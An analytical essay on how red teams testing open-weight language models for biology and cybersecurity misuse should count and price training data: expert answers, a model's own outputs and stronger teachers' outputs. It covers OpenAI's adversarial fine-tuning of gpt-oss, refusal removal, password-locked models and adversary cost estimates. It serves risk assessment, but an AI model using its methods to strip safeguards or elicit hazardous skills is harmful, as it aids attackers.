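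A better model doesn't make a physical experiment any faster. For example, a model can already write plausible instructions for growing a large, clear alum crystal, because books describe the procedure. But to find out whether a new version of the procedure works better, somebody has to prepare the solution and wait for the crystal to grow.

If each attempt takes two weeks and one in four succeeds, 1,000 successful examples take about 4,000 attempts. With ten jars running at once, that is 800 weeks, or about 15 years. A hundred jars would cut the time to 80 weeks but need more space, materials and people. The same number of attempts at a programming task might take an afternoon.

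A pass-or-fail result also leaves out much of what a model could learn from an experiment. If the crystal comes out cloudy, the cause might be dust, rapid cooling or a draught from the window. An expert watching the work might spot the cause on the first day. That observation is useful training data that the model might not produce itself and a photograph of the finished crystal might not show.

A simulation can sometimes replace an experiment, but only if someone has already compared it with real results. Written tests are a weaker substitute. OpenAI, for example, has tested models on questions about laboratory protocols, but correct answers don't show whether a beginner could carry out the model's instructions.

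This makes the skill harder to teach and the risk harder to measure, because a red team without a laboratory can't tell whether a model's instructions work. An adversary without a laboratory can't select the ones that work, but the model's first attempt might happen to be good enough.

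## What data have published assessments allowed themselves?

Developers of open-weight models rarely report trying to train their own models for harm. Casper and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that, to their knowledge, OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported doing this before release.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, which the company released in August 2025. OpenAI's researchers trained a near-final version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, and listed the kinds of data they used.

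### The adversary OpenAI assumed

OpenAI assumed an adversary that understands machine learning, has good reinforcement learning software, has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, and can collect data in the field where it wants to do harm. This adversary can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch, but it can train the finished model much further. OpenAI's researchers simulated this adversary using the company's most effective internal reinforcement learning methods.

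METR, which reviewed an early draft, had asked OpenAI to clarify what it assumed about computing, expertise and access to data. The published description gives a figure for computing but doesn't specify how many training examples the adversary can get, what they may cost or who may write them.

A given budget buys far more worked answers from a model than from human experts. If the adversary has $1 million, it buys about 5,800 answers from experts at Mercor's average pay rate, assuming two hours per answer. At GPT-5's launch price, the same sum buys 50 million answers of 2,000 tokens each, not counting the cost of hidden reasoning or of answers that a checker rejects.

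An adversary needs computing time to generate answers with an open-weight teacher or the target model itself. OpenAI had already allowed a seven-figure budget for computing time, so its assumptions permit a very large amount of model-written data, although it didn't present them that way.

### Who wrote the training data

The table sorts the data by origin. The hacking challenges come from "capture the flag" competitions, in which contestants look for text hidden in a practice system. Finding it proves that they succeeded, so a computer can check the answer.

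| Origin | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Public sources | Question sets on biology and chemistry | 264 competition challenges |
| OpenAI's own collections | Biology and chemistry sets, one of them made with the company Gryphon Scientific, and web-browsing tasks from an earlier product | None listed |
| A stronger model | Laboratory protocols into which OpenAI's o3 had introduced errors | Successful attempts by a forerunner of o3 |
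| gpt-oss itself | Its attempts during reinforcement learning | Its attempts during reinforcement learning, and its rewordings of the stronger model's attempts |

OpenAI's source list names an outside partner for only one of the internal biology sets, so the second row may include some model-written material too.

OpenAI counted the tasks as data but treated the attempts in the last row as part of the training, so the attempts don't appear in its list of data. Both main training runs used reinforcement learning, which means gpt-oss learned from text it had written itself.

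In the protocols with errors, for example, a stronger model supplies both the question and the answer. If a bread recipe calls for dissolving the yeast in lukewarm water, the model might change "lukewarm" to "boiling" and record the change. The trainer can then ask another model what is wrong with the recipe and check its answer against the record, without needing a baker to write the question or the answer. The method works because planting an error is easier than finding one. However, it covers only the errors the stronger model generates, and an experienced baker might know of mistakes that no recipe mentions.

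OpenAI built this dataset of o3-written errors in response to METR, which had recommended training on data more like ProtocolQA, a test that asks for the errors in laboratory protocols. o3 had already passed the expert baseline on the three other biology tests, but not on this one. METR thought ProtocolQA was especially important for deciding whether a model had reached OpenAI's "High" level of capability.

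The timetable may have influenced who wrote the questions. OpenAI accepted recommendations only if its staff could carry them out within 14 business days using data they could obtain, a deadline that an adversary who has downloaded the weights does not face. A model can write thousands of questions in that time, but a panel of specialists would probably need longer.

### Biology: large gains, with experts still ahead

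The trained model did substantially better on many biology tests. OpenAI's researchers attribute most of the improvement to the model no longer refusing and being able to search the web. On one test of long written answers, the gain was elicitation, since the released model scored about zero because it refused the questions, while the trained version passed the expert baseline of about 20%.

On ProtocolQA, which tests finding errors in protocols, the model stayed below the expert baseline of 54% even after training on the o3-written errors. It also fell short on a new test that OpenAI built from 52 protocols. PhD specialists had used these protocols in their own laboratories and written them down for the test, so the model couldn't have read them online.

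One possible explanation is that the errors o3 planted were poor training data for this skill. Because o3 was below the expert baseline at finding errors, the ones it planted may have been easier or less realistic than the mistakes people make at a lab bench. The same number of expert-written errors might have taught gpt-oss more, or the model might have been unable to learn the skill from either source. OpenAI's main results can't separate these explanations because it trained the model on all the sources together. Separating them would require training one copy of the model on o3's errors and another on the experts' errors, then comparing the two.

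The trained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of the four main biology tests and did worse on the other three. On further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with web browsing. OpenAI concluded that releasing the model might add a little to the biological capabilities already available. OpenAI hadn't given the other open models the same training, so the comparison probably understates what an adversary could do with them.

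The red team also left out the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered from its pre-training text. They acknowledge that including them might have raised the scores further, because many harmful capabilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning. But they had used only about half as much of several biology datasets as they did for another model, o4-mini, and the two models still performed about equally well on biology tests. More general biology text may therefore not help much, though the comparison doesn't show what the most hazardous documents would add.

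#### Could a novice have done this?

OpenAI notes in a footnote that a novice probably couldn't assemble some of the biology datasets, and it considers this a strength of the study. Its High level for biology applies to models that give novices meaningful help creating known threats, so a red team with better data than a novice could collect should overestimate what a novice could achieve. Redwood Research's human-bounding elicitation relies on the same reasoning.

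But a skilled group could train the model and post the new weights online, and the novice would only have to download them. Thousands of open models already circulate with their safeguards deliberately removed, according to Casper and colleagues. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and then releases the result. OpenAI's assumptions excluded that case, and METR notes that OpenAI hadn't asked it to consider actors with more resources than the imagined adversary.

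### Cybersecurity: 264 challenges and almost no gain

For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained gpt-oss on challenges from school and university competitions, and on others with no difficulty rating. It kept the professional challenges for the final test. The trained model did slightly better on these than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. Without hints, every model scored zero on five simulated computer networks, which require longer chains of steps. No version of gpt-oss beat o3 on any of the cybersecurity tests.

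Removing refusals and adding web browsing, the two changes that had helped most in biology, helped little in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused a cybersecurity task, so there were no refusals to remove. The trained model didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most of its failures had little to do with security. It misjudged time limits, struggled with its tools, and gave up on promising approaches too soon.

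OpenAI then had a forerunner of o3 attempt the school and unrated challenges, and fine-tuned gpt-oss on the successful attempts. In a second version, gpt-oss reworded each message before training to make the text easier to imitate. Neither version helped. The researchers also let gpt-oss propose several next steps at each point and choose the best. They report that none of these extra methods added more than four percentage points or brought the model up to o3's level.

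This seems odd given the large gains from teacher data in mathematics. The choice of challenges may explain it, because gpt-oss already did well on the school challenges, and a student learns little from a teacher's solutions to problems it can mostly solve. The rewording failed, which also suggests that an unfamiliar writing style wasn't the main obstacle. A stronger model's outputs did help in Kaunismaa and colleagues' hazardous chemistry study, perhaps because chemistry depends more on facts, which a teacher can pass on in its answers.

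### What can a failed training run show?

OpenAI's researchers weren't surprised by the small gain in cybersecurity. The company had already put gpt-oss through extensive reinforcement learning, including training in the general skills it still lacked on these tasks. If a developer has already drawn out most of what a model can do, an adversary who repeats similar training will gain little.

On that reading, the result is informative but not necessarily reassuring. It means that the model's score at release is close to what this kind of training can reach, so an adversary gets the benefit of the developer's work by downloading the model. The result also doesn't carry over to other open models, because one that had received less training from its developer might improve a great deal from the same 264 challenges.

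The data could also have been too limited. OpenAI describes its training sets as relatively small and incomplete. They contained plenty of cryptography challenges but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. A model that failed to improve after training on such challenges might still improve after training on real flaws.

Small tests make it even harder to distinguish a modest gain from none. If a model solves half of the 100 challenges in a test, the standard error of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such scores, if they are independent, is about 7 points, so a real improvement of four points could easily go unnoticed. Using the same challenges for both models and repeating the attempts reduces this noise. OpenAI did repeat attempts, but it calculated its margins of error for cybersecurity by resampling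 the attempts at each challenge, so the margins don't reflect how much the result might vary with a different set of challenges.

METR suggests, but doesn't require, that red teams check whether their method would detect a hidden capability. They can run the whole evaluation on a password-locked model, whose skills researchers have deliberately hidden, and see whether the locking changes the final score. If the 264 challenges had restored a hidden hacking skill in such a model, their failure to improve gpt-oss would be stronger evidence that gpt-oss had little hidden skill to bring out.

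The biology run is a partial substitute. It used the same kind of reinforcement learning and raised scores considerably, so the training software evidently worked. But most of the gain came from ending refusals and from browsing, so the run doesn't show that the method could have taught gpt-oss a new skill in either field.

### Claude 3 and a weaker teacher

In an older assessment, done before Claude 3's release in March 2024, Anthropic tested a version of Opus, the largest Claude 3 model, that refused fewer requests. Greenblatt and colleagues, citing a separate evaluations report by the company, say that Anthropic brought out the model's hazardous capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. That earlier Claude was presumably weaker than the model it helped to train, whereas OpenAI's o3 was mostly stronger than the one it helped to train.

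Greenblatt and colleagues reported that weak demonstrations often left their password-locked models far below their real ability, however many were used, so allowing more of this data would not have reliably fixed the problem. On two of their four tasks, though, the locked models improved slightly after training on answers from the same model they were already imitating.

It isn't clear how much this affected the Claude 3 results. The weak teacher in those experiments was Llama-7B, and an earlier Claude may have been much closer to Opus than Llama-7B was to the hidden skills. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* does contain signs that the tests underestimated Opus. Opus did worse than the older Claude 2.1 on some experimental questions about biological design, and Anthropic took this as a hint that it had under-elicited the model. The company also thought better prompting and fine-tuning might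 fix some of the cybersecurity failures.

None of the results crossed Anthropic's warning thresholds. On one cybersecurity task, Opus succeeded in 30% of attempts, but only after substantial hints. Anthropic said it had set its thresholds with extra margin because it knew its elicitation was imperfect. Such a margin can absorb some of the error from weak demonstrations, provided someone knows roughly how large that error is.

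These tests are now mainly of historical interest because Claude 3 is several generations old and Anthropic said at the time that its methods were still improving.

### What the written guidance says about data

METR's elicitation guidelines contain no rule for synthetic or self-generated data. The EU and several developers have set out general principles for matching a red team to an adversary, but these cover the adversary's skills and resources and do not address whether a model may write the training examples.

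#### METR's guidelines

METR asks evaluators to do at least basic fine-tuning, so that the model follows instructions, uses tools and works steadily towards a goal. It also asks them to do as much further elicitation as they can. Evaluators practise on one set of tasks and measure the result on another. If the model fails at the practice tasks because it lacks a real skill, evaluators should make a good-faith effort to train it or improve its tools. They may stop after dealing with the five most important causes of failure if new ones keep appearing.

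The guidelines do restrict the content of the training data. It should not include solutions to the test tasks, and METR suggests collecting fine-tuning data from a separate set of tasks. This applies whether a person or a model writes the data, because a teacher model that has memorised a test could pass the answers to its student, just as a careless contractor could. OpenAI faced a similar problem when it let gpt-oss browse the web during the hacking challenges, so it had o3 search for sites with published solutions and then blocked them.

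METR separates easily fixed failures from real ones partly by whether "a relatively small amount of training data" would remove them, but it doesn't say how small. Fifty demonstrations might seem small if an expert has to write them, while 50,000 might seem small if a computer can generate them overnight.

One clause could indirectly cover self-generated data. At the end, evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. A footnote limits this to known methods that would predictably produce a large gain. In 2024, training a model on its own unchecked answers would hardly have counted as one. After the results that several groups published in 2026, an evaluator who hadn't tried it on a programming test might hesitate to make that declaration, although the method doesn't work on every model.

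METR presents all of this as an early draft, labelled version 0.1 on its *Resources* page. The page says that a small, experienced team should be able to do this much elicitation within a month. That limits the evaluators' labour, but it limits data only as far as data takes labour to produce. A team could generate far more examples in a month today than in 2024. METR also recommends a safety margin for later improvements, but its preliminary experiments to estimate those improvements used agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Those models are too old to show how much self-generated data would add now.

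#### The European code

The European Commission released its voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* on 10 July 2025 to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the code's safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their most advanced models, and thinks it may influence practice elsewhere.

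The code, as the Future of Life Institute describes it, requires testing methods to match the abilities of likely misusers, which presumably include obtaining training data. But applying this principle requires deciding what data a likely misuser could get. Two companies could both accept the principle and still disagree about whether a small group could obtain 10,000 good answers from a stronger model.

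#### Developers' own frameworks

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) surveys the safety frameworks that twelve developers had published by 21 April 2026. Several developers promise realism in general terms. Microsoft says the resources it puts into elicitation should reflect those available to the people it is worried about. OpenAI aims for the high end of what such people could achieve. Meta considers money and access to computing, restricted materials and laboratories. None of the passages Zhang quotes on this point mentions training data.

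Most of the descriptions of adversaries are too vague to yield a data budget. Some frameworks refer to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining either term, and four of the twelve don't describe an adversary at all for biological, chemical or cyber threats. Magic, a company that builds programming models, gives the most specific description, of a malicious person with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Even that description omits how many worked answers the person could obtain, and from whom.

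Zhang's own proposal has the same gap. Developers would rate an adversary on six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Access to data isn't one of them. Some of the six affect it, because an adversary with knowledge of the field can write demonstrations and one with money can buy them. But a group that scored low on both could still download a capable open model and have it write the demonstrations.

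An outside reviewer can raise the question case by case, as METR did with gpt-oss. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, has a section on external review of the company's risk reports. In the gpt-oss review, OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance for High capability in biology and chemistry, but it didn't share them. Without the thresholds, an outsider can't tell whether a few more points from better training data would have changed the decision to release the model.

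#### Open-weight developers

Data assumptions matter most for open-weight models, because the developer can't withdraw a model if the assumptions are wrong. These models also have the least published guidance. Casper and colleagues say the field has no standard procedure for testing models against harmful modification. They add that the contents of a fine-tuning dataset can strongly affect the result, and that researchers haven't yet tried distillation as a deliberate attack on models built to resist tampering.

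Zhang found that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had mostly not published descriptions of the adversaries they worry about. Anyone who wants to know what a malicious group could teach one of their models must choose the data and run the training themselves, after the weights are public.

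## Should the target model's own outputs count as free data?

An adversary who has the target model's weights can generate as many answers with it as their computing budget allows. Published guidance leaves each red team to decide whether to train on those answers and what cost to assign them.

Part of the disagreement is about what "free" means. The model writes the answers, so no expert has to, but somebody still has to find tasks, check the answers and pay for computing.

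### The case for yes

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) built an assessment on nearly this principle in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*. They imagined an adversary with an open model and a fixed amount of computing, but no experts, stronger model or outside information. The model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, attempted 54 practice challenges from a hacking competition for high school students. The researchers fine-tuned it on its 33 successful attempts, without any human-written demonstrations, and it then did better than the original on 36 new challenges from the same competition.

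Their best-known figure is larger but less relevant to training data. With eight hours on one high-end chip, costing under $36, an adversary could raise the score from 58% by more than 40% in relative terms. The most effective method was to let the model revise its instructions and retry the same challenge, with a computer checking each attempt. Training the model on its own successes took more computing, so it was less attractive on such a small budget.

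The simplest argument for counting a model's own answers as free is that anyone with the weights can produce them. A red team that refuses to use them assumes that the adversary will too. But the weights don't come with tasks or a way to check the answers. Wei and colleagues relied on challenges that people had already written for students, each with an automatic check for solutions. They argue that hacking is unusually well suited to self-improvement because success is usually easy to recognise, so their result may not carry over to fields where success is harder to recognise.

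A second argument is that if the data budget measures how much scarce expertise an attack takes, an answer that no expert wrote shouldn't be priced as if an expert had written it. This seems right, but it doesn't cover methods in which the model sees an expert's reference answer while writing its own.

Leaving out the model's own answers can also make it look safer than it is. In the Apple group's experiment, one model's programming score rose by almost 13 points after it was trained on its own unchecked answers. Even a generous supply of expert answers can't be relied on to teach a model everything it could learn from itself, since 50 solutions from a reasoning model taught a student model much more mathematics than 50 from human volunteers. A red team that wants an upper bound on what the model can do has to try training it on both its own answers and expert ones.

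Wei and colleagues give another reason for letting the adversary use only the model's own attempts. If a red team adds outside information, it becomes unclear whether the model or the outside source created the risk. They connect this to American liability law, which may require developers to consider foreseeable modifications of their models. Their rule makes it easier to isolate the model's contribution to the risk, but a real adversary has no reason to avoid outside information.

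### The case for no

One objection to counting these outputs as free is that tasks, checks, computing and engineering skill all cost money. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) use similar reasoning in a rule for estimating how much computing went into a model. Developers should include the computing used to generate private synthetic data, even data they threw away. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the estimate should cover all 100, because the developer needed all 100 to find the 10. The rule helps determine which models face stricter regulation and doesn't measure how dangerous they are, but the same reasoning applies to an adversary's costs.

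Engineering skill is harder to price. Redwood Research judges a red team by whether it matches the adversary in labour and skills, and a group that can't get the training loop to work can't get the data, however little each answer costs. But one skilled person can publish the software or the trained weights for everyone else to use. Either way, these costs justify putting a price on self-generated answers but don't justify leaving them out.

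A more serious problem is that unlimited free data can make a budget meaningless. Suppose a red team lets a model guess codes for a ten-digit lock until one works, then trains it on that code. With enough computing, the team could report that it had taught the model the code with no expert data. The same applies to any skill that a checker can recognise. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance, so there is no clear point at which to stop.

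The best reply is to limit compute instead of data, as Wei and colleagues did. That limit can also be too low. Zhang cites work by the UK's AI Security Institute which found that evaluations with small token budgets had underestimated models, because models succeed at more cyber tasks when they can use more tokens. Wei and colleagues suggest that assessors increase the number of attempts and steps until the score stops rising, and show that it has stopped. This is sensible but can fail when progress comes suddenly, as it did with the invented programming language.

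Results also become hard to compare. Two red teams could both report using 100 expert demonstrations even if one had added a thousand of the model's own attempts and the other a million. Casper and colleagues' complaint that the field has no agreed metric applies here too. But banning self-generated data wouldn't make the two teams comparable, since their 100 demonstrations might differ greatly in length and quality. It would help more if both reported how many attempts they used. Zhang also wants developers to state their assumptions about the adversary before testing, much as medical researchers register their analysis plans before a trial. Developers then couldn't choose a convenient budget after seeing the score.

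### Charging for each input separately

A middle position is to allow self-generated answers but count everything used to produce them. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) recommend itemised accounts for a related purpose, telling regulators what it took to develop a model. They note that machine-generated data is cheap but takes a lot of computing, while human-written data is expensive but takes none. A developer can therefore make a project look small in either money or computing by using more of the other. A red team that reports only its expert demonstrations, or only its computing, can mislead readers in the same way.

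The table shows how an assessor might divide the costs of training a model to write calendar software.

| Item | What to count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expert answers | Worked answers written by people, including any that the model sees while writing its own | A programmer's finished program |
| Task statements | Questions or instructions for the model to attempt | A request for a program that gives the date of Easter |
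| Checks | Tests, answer keys, and the time people spend judging answers | Twenty past dates of Easter, turned into tests |
| Computing | Every attempt, including the discarded ones, and the training itself | Ten attempts for each program that passes |
| Outside information | Documents and other models' outputs | One factory's holiday calendar |

Self-generated answers add nothing to the first row. They always add to the computing, and they usually require tasks and checks as well.

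*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) offers a precedent for pricing these items, since it measures a model's danger by how much it could reduce an attacker's costs. But a single total cost can hide a shortage that money won't fix. For example, an adversary can't buy 1,000 expert answers at any price without finding a biologist willing to keep quiet. The same applies to engineering skill, so an assessor should state the hours and skills involved as well as the cost.

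Whether to count failed experiments is harder to decide. The Commission lets developers leave out failed attempts at generating synthetic data, whereas Casper, Bailey and Schreier would count everything a project spends. An adversary who has to discover a working method must run the failed experiments too, while one who has read about the method needs only the final run. An assessor can give both figures, and should use the one without failures when the method is already public.

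### A worked example

All the prices in this example are assumptions. An adversary wants 1,000 worked answers, and experts charge $150 for each, including the task, for a total of $150,000.

The adversary could instead pay $20 for each task with a check and have the target model attempt it at $0.05 a time, keeping one accepted answer per task. For comparison, Zhang gives a price of $3 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.5, an open model, in April 2026. At that price, $0.05 buys about 16,700 tokens. Since an accepted answer takes 1/a attempts on average,

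total cost = 1,000 × ($20 + $0.05/a)

| Pass rate (a) | Attempts | Tasks and checks | Attempts' cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10,000 | $20,000 | $500 | $20,500 |
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| 1 in 2,600 | 2.6 million | $20,000 | $130,000 | $150,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 million | $20,000 | $500,000 | $520,000 |

The two methods break even when $20 + $0.05/a = $150, which gives a pass rate of 1 in 2,600. The example leaves out fine-tuning on the finished answers because it costs about the same with either method.

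An assessor who treated the model's attempts as free would calculate a total of $20,000 in every row. That total would be too low by $500 at a pass rate of 1 in 10 and by $500,000 at 1 in 10,000, so the approximation is reasonable when the model already succeeds fairly often but very bad when it almost always fails.

The choice can change which adversaries look capable of paying. Zhang sorts adversaries into financial tiers, two of which run from $1,000 to $50,000 and from $50,000 to $1 million. Of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all fell in the lower of these tiers or below it. Expert demonstrations at $150,000 would have been far beyond what those groups spent, while self-generated answers at $20,500 would not. (What past groups spent on other kinds of attack is only a rough guide to what a future one could raise.)

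An adversary can also combine the two methods. Suppose the pass rate is 1 in 10,000, and training on 50 expert answers raises it to 1 in 100. The expert answers cost $7,500 and the other 950 cost $25 each, for a total of $31,250, which is much less than either method costs alone. Similarly, Greenblatt and colleagues found that a few mediocre demonstrations made training password-locked models on their own attempts work much better. An assessment that tests expert data and self-generated data only separately could therefore miss the cheapest method.

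The $20 price per task may be the most optimistic assumption. Barber and Denain's interviewees put the usual price of a task with a grader at $200 to $2,000. At $200, one accepted answer costs more than an expert's $150 even if the model succeeds on its first attempt. To pay less than the expert's price, the adversary would have to collect several answers to each task or find tasks that already come with checks, as many programming exercises do.

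### What if the checker accepts wrong answers?

Suppose the checker accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. The adversary could pay an expert an assumed $30 to review each accepted answer, and keep trying until 1,000 are confirmed correct.

| How often the model is really right | Cost of 1,000 accepted answers | Correct answers among them | Cost of 1,000 correct answers with expert review |
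|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About $20,500 | 917 | About $53,200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About $25,000 | 10 | About $3.55 million |

For the easier skill, the checker's mistakes do little harm, and even with expert review the answers cost about a third of what experts would charge to write them. For the harder skill, 1,000 accepted answers cost $25,000, compared with $520,000 with a perfect checker, but only because about 99% of them are wrong. An expert must review about 101 accepted answers to find each correct one, which costs far more than having experts write the answers.

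Wrong answers may still be useful if the model only needs to learn from them how to work through a problem, as in Du and colleagues' experiment.

### Should a teacher's outputs be free too?

The answer depends on what the adversary can get. Casper, Bailey and Schreier would exclude the cost of producing open resources, partly because these already provide a "zero-effort capability floor". The Commission likewise lets developers leave out the compute used to generate publicly available synthetic data. By the same reasoning, an assessor can treat an open-weight teacher much like the target model and count only the cost of running it. If somebody has already published the teacher's answers, the assessor can leave out that cost too.

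A closed teacher model's outputs have a list price, but that price matters only if the model answers the prompts. Red teams at large developers can also use internal models that outsiders can't buy access to. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, for example, OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss on solutions from an internal predecessor of o3. Such data can help establish an upper bound, as long as the assessor says that an adversary couldn't have obtained it at the time.

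The set of available teachers also changes over time. An open-weight model may match a closed teacher within months, while an open-weight target stays in circulation for years. An assessor deciding whether to release such a target could reasonably assume that adversaries will later be able to download a teacher as good as today's best closed one.

There is less agreement about whether to count the cost of creating the teacher. Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn of a "distillation loophole", in which a developer makes a model look cheap by training it on the outputs of an expensive one. Their example is DeepSeek's V3, whose widely quoted $6 million budget leaves out the computing used for R1. They praised the draft of the Commission's guidelines because the draft counted teacher models, but the final version lets developers leave out the computing used to train them.

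That exemption makes sense for an adversary's budget. Somebody who downloads R1 doesn't have to pay for its training, just as somebody who buys a textbook doesn't pay for the author's education. But if the adversary makes the teacher, for instance by putting a copy of the target model through reinforcement learning, the budget should include the cost of that training.

### Does the danger come from the target or the teacher?

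In the hazardous chemistry study by Kaunismaa and colleagues, training the student on a stronger model's outputs helped far more than training it on its own outputs. An assessment limited to self-generated data would have missed that improvement, and reporting only the final score would have credited the student with an ability that came largely from the stronger model.

To separate the two, a red team can test several models on the same tasks. These scores are invented:

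| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Target model, with good prompting | 20 |
| Target model, trained on its own outputs | 30 |
| Target model, trained on the teacher's outputs | 60 |
| Older open model, trained on the same teacher's outputs | 55 |
| Teacher | 70 |

An adversary who can use the teacher's outputs can raise the target model's score to 60, so that is the figure to use for how dangerous the target could become. How much danger its release would add also depends on what the adversary already has. If they can already use the teacher, which scores 70, for the dangerous task, the target adds nothing on this test. It might still be useful to them if it is cheaper to run or works offline.

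Now suppose the teacher refuses the dangerous task but answers related questions that look harmless. Without the target model, the adversary could train the older open model and reach 55, so releasing the target adds 5 points. If the older model had reached only 25 after the same training, the release would add 35. The teacher's outputs are the same in both cases, but their share of the danger depends on what other models can learn from them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* compared gpt-oss with open models that hadn't had the same extra training, which probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added to the risk.

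If an assessment measures only added risk, two developers who release equally capable models in the same week can each truthfully say that their model adds nothing to what the other provides. OpenAI's researchers also warn that a series of releases could each add a little risk until open models become very dangerous. An assessment therefore needs to report the target model's score after training as well as its lead over other models.

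### What an assessment should report

Developers' safety frameworks give little of this detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 75% for matching its testing effort to the resources of likely adversaries, but still called for details of what resources it had assumed and how much computing it used for fine-tuning.

To let readers apply their own accounting to the training data, an assessment would have to include:

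- how many worked answers people wrote, what expertise they had and how long they took
- how many tasks the red team used and where it got them
- how the checker worked, and how often it was wrong on a sample that somebody reviewed by hand
- how many attempts the target model made, how long they were and how many the checker accepted
- how much computing went into generating answers, training and failed runs
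- which documents and teacher models the red team used, when, and on what terms an outsider could get them
- how many hours the red team worked and what skills it needed

The pass rate should be broken down by task, because a few very hard tasks can account for most of the cost. In the worked example, if 990 tasks have a pass rate of 1 in 10 and the other ten have a pass rate of 1 in 100,000, the 990 cost about $20,300 in total and the ten cost $50,200. A sensible adversary would skip those ten or pay an expert $1,500 to answer them, but a reader who saw only the average pass rate wouldn't know that.

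Quantities are more useful than prices alone because prices change. If attempts became ten times cheaper, the $520,000 in the last row of the worked example would fall to $70,000, and the break-even pass rate would move from 1 in 2,600 to 1 in 26,000. A reader can update these figures only if the report gives the number of attempts.

Scores at several budgets are also more informative than one final score. Wei and colleagues plotted performance against computing cost, so readers can find the result for the budget they consider realistic. A red team could draw similar curves for training with no outside answers, with expert answers, with a teacher's outputs, and with combinations of these.

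Some details could help an adversary. Zhang proposes a public registry of assessments that leaves out sensitive dual-use information. The number of tasks and attempts would rarely be sensitive, but the tasks themselves might be.

Readers could then replace any assumption they disagree with. Someone who thinks an adversary could find suitable tasks and tests online might change the $20 in the worked example to zero. At a pass rate of 1 in 10, the 1,000 answers would then cost $500. Someone who thinks specialists would have to write the tasks and tests might change the $20 to $2,000, which would bring the cost to about $2 million at the same pass rate.
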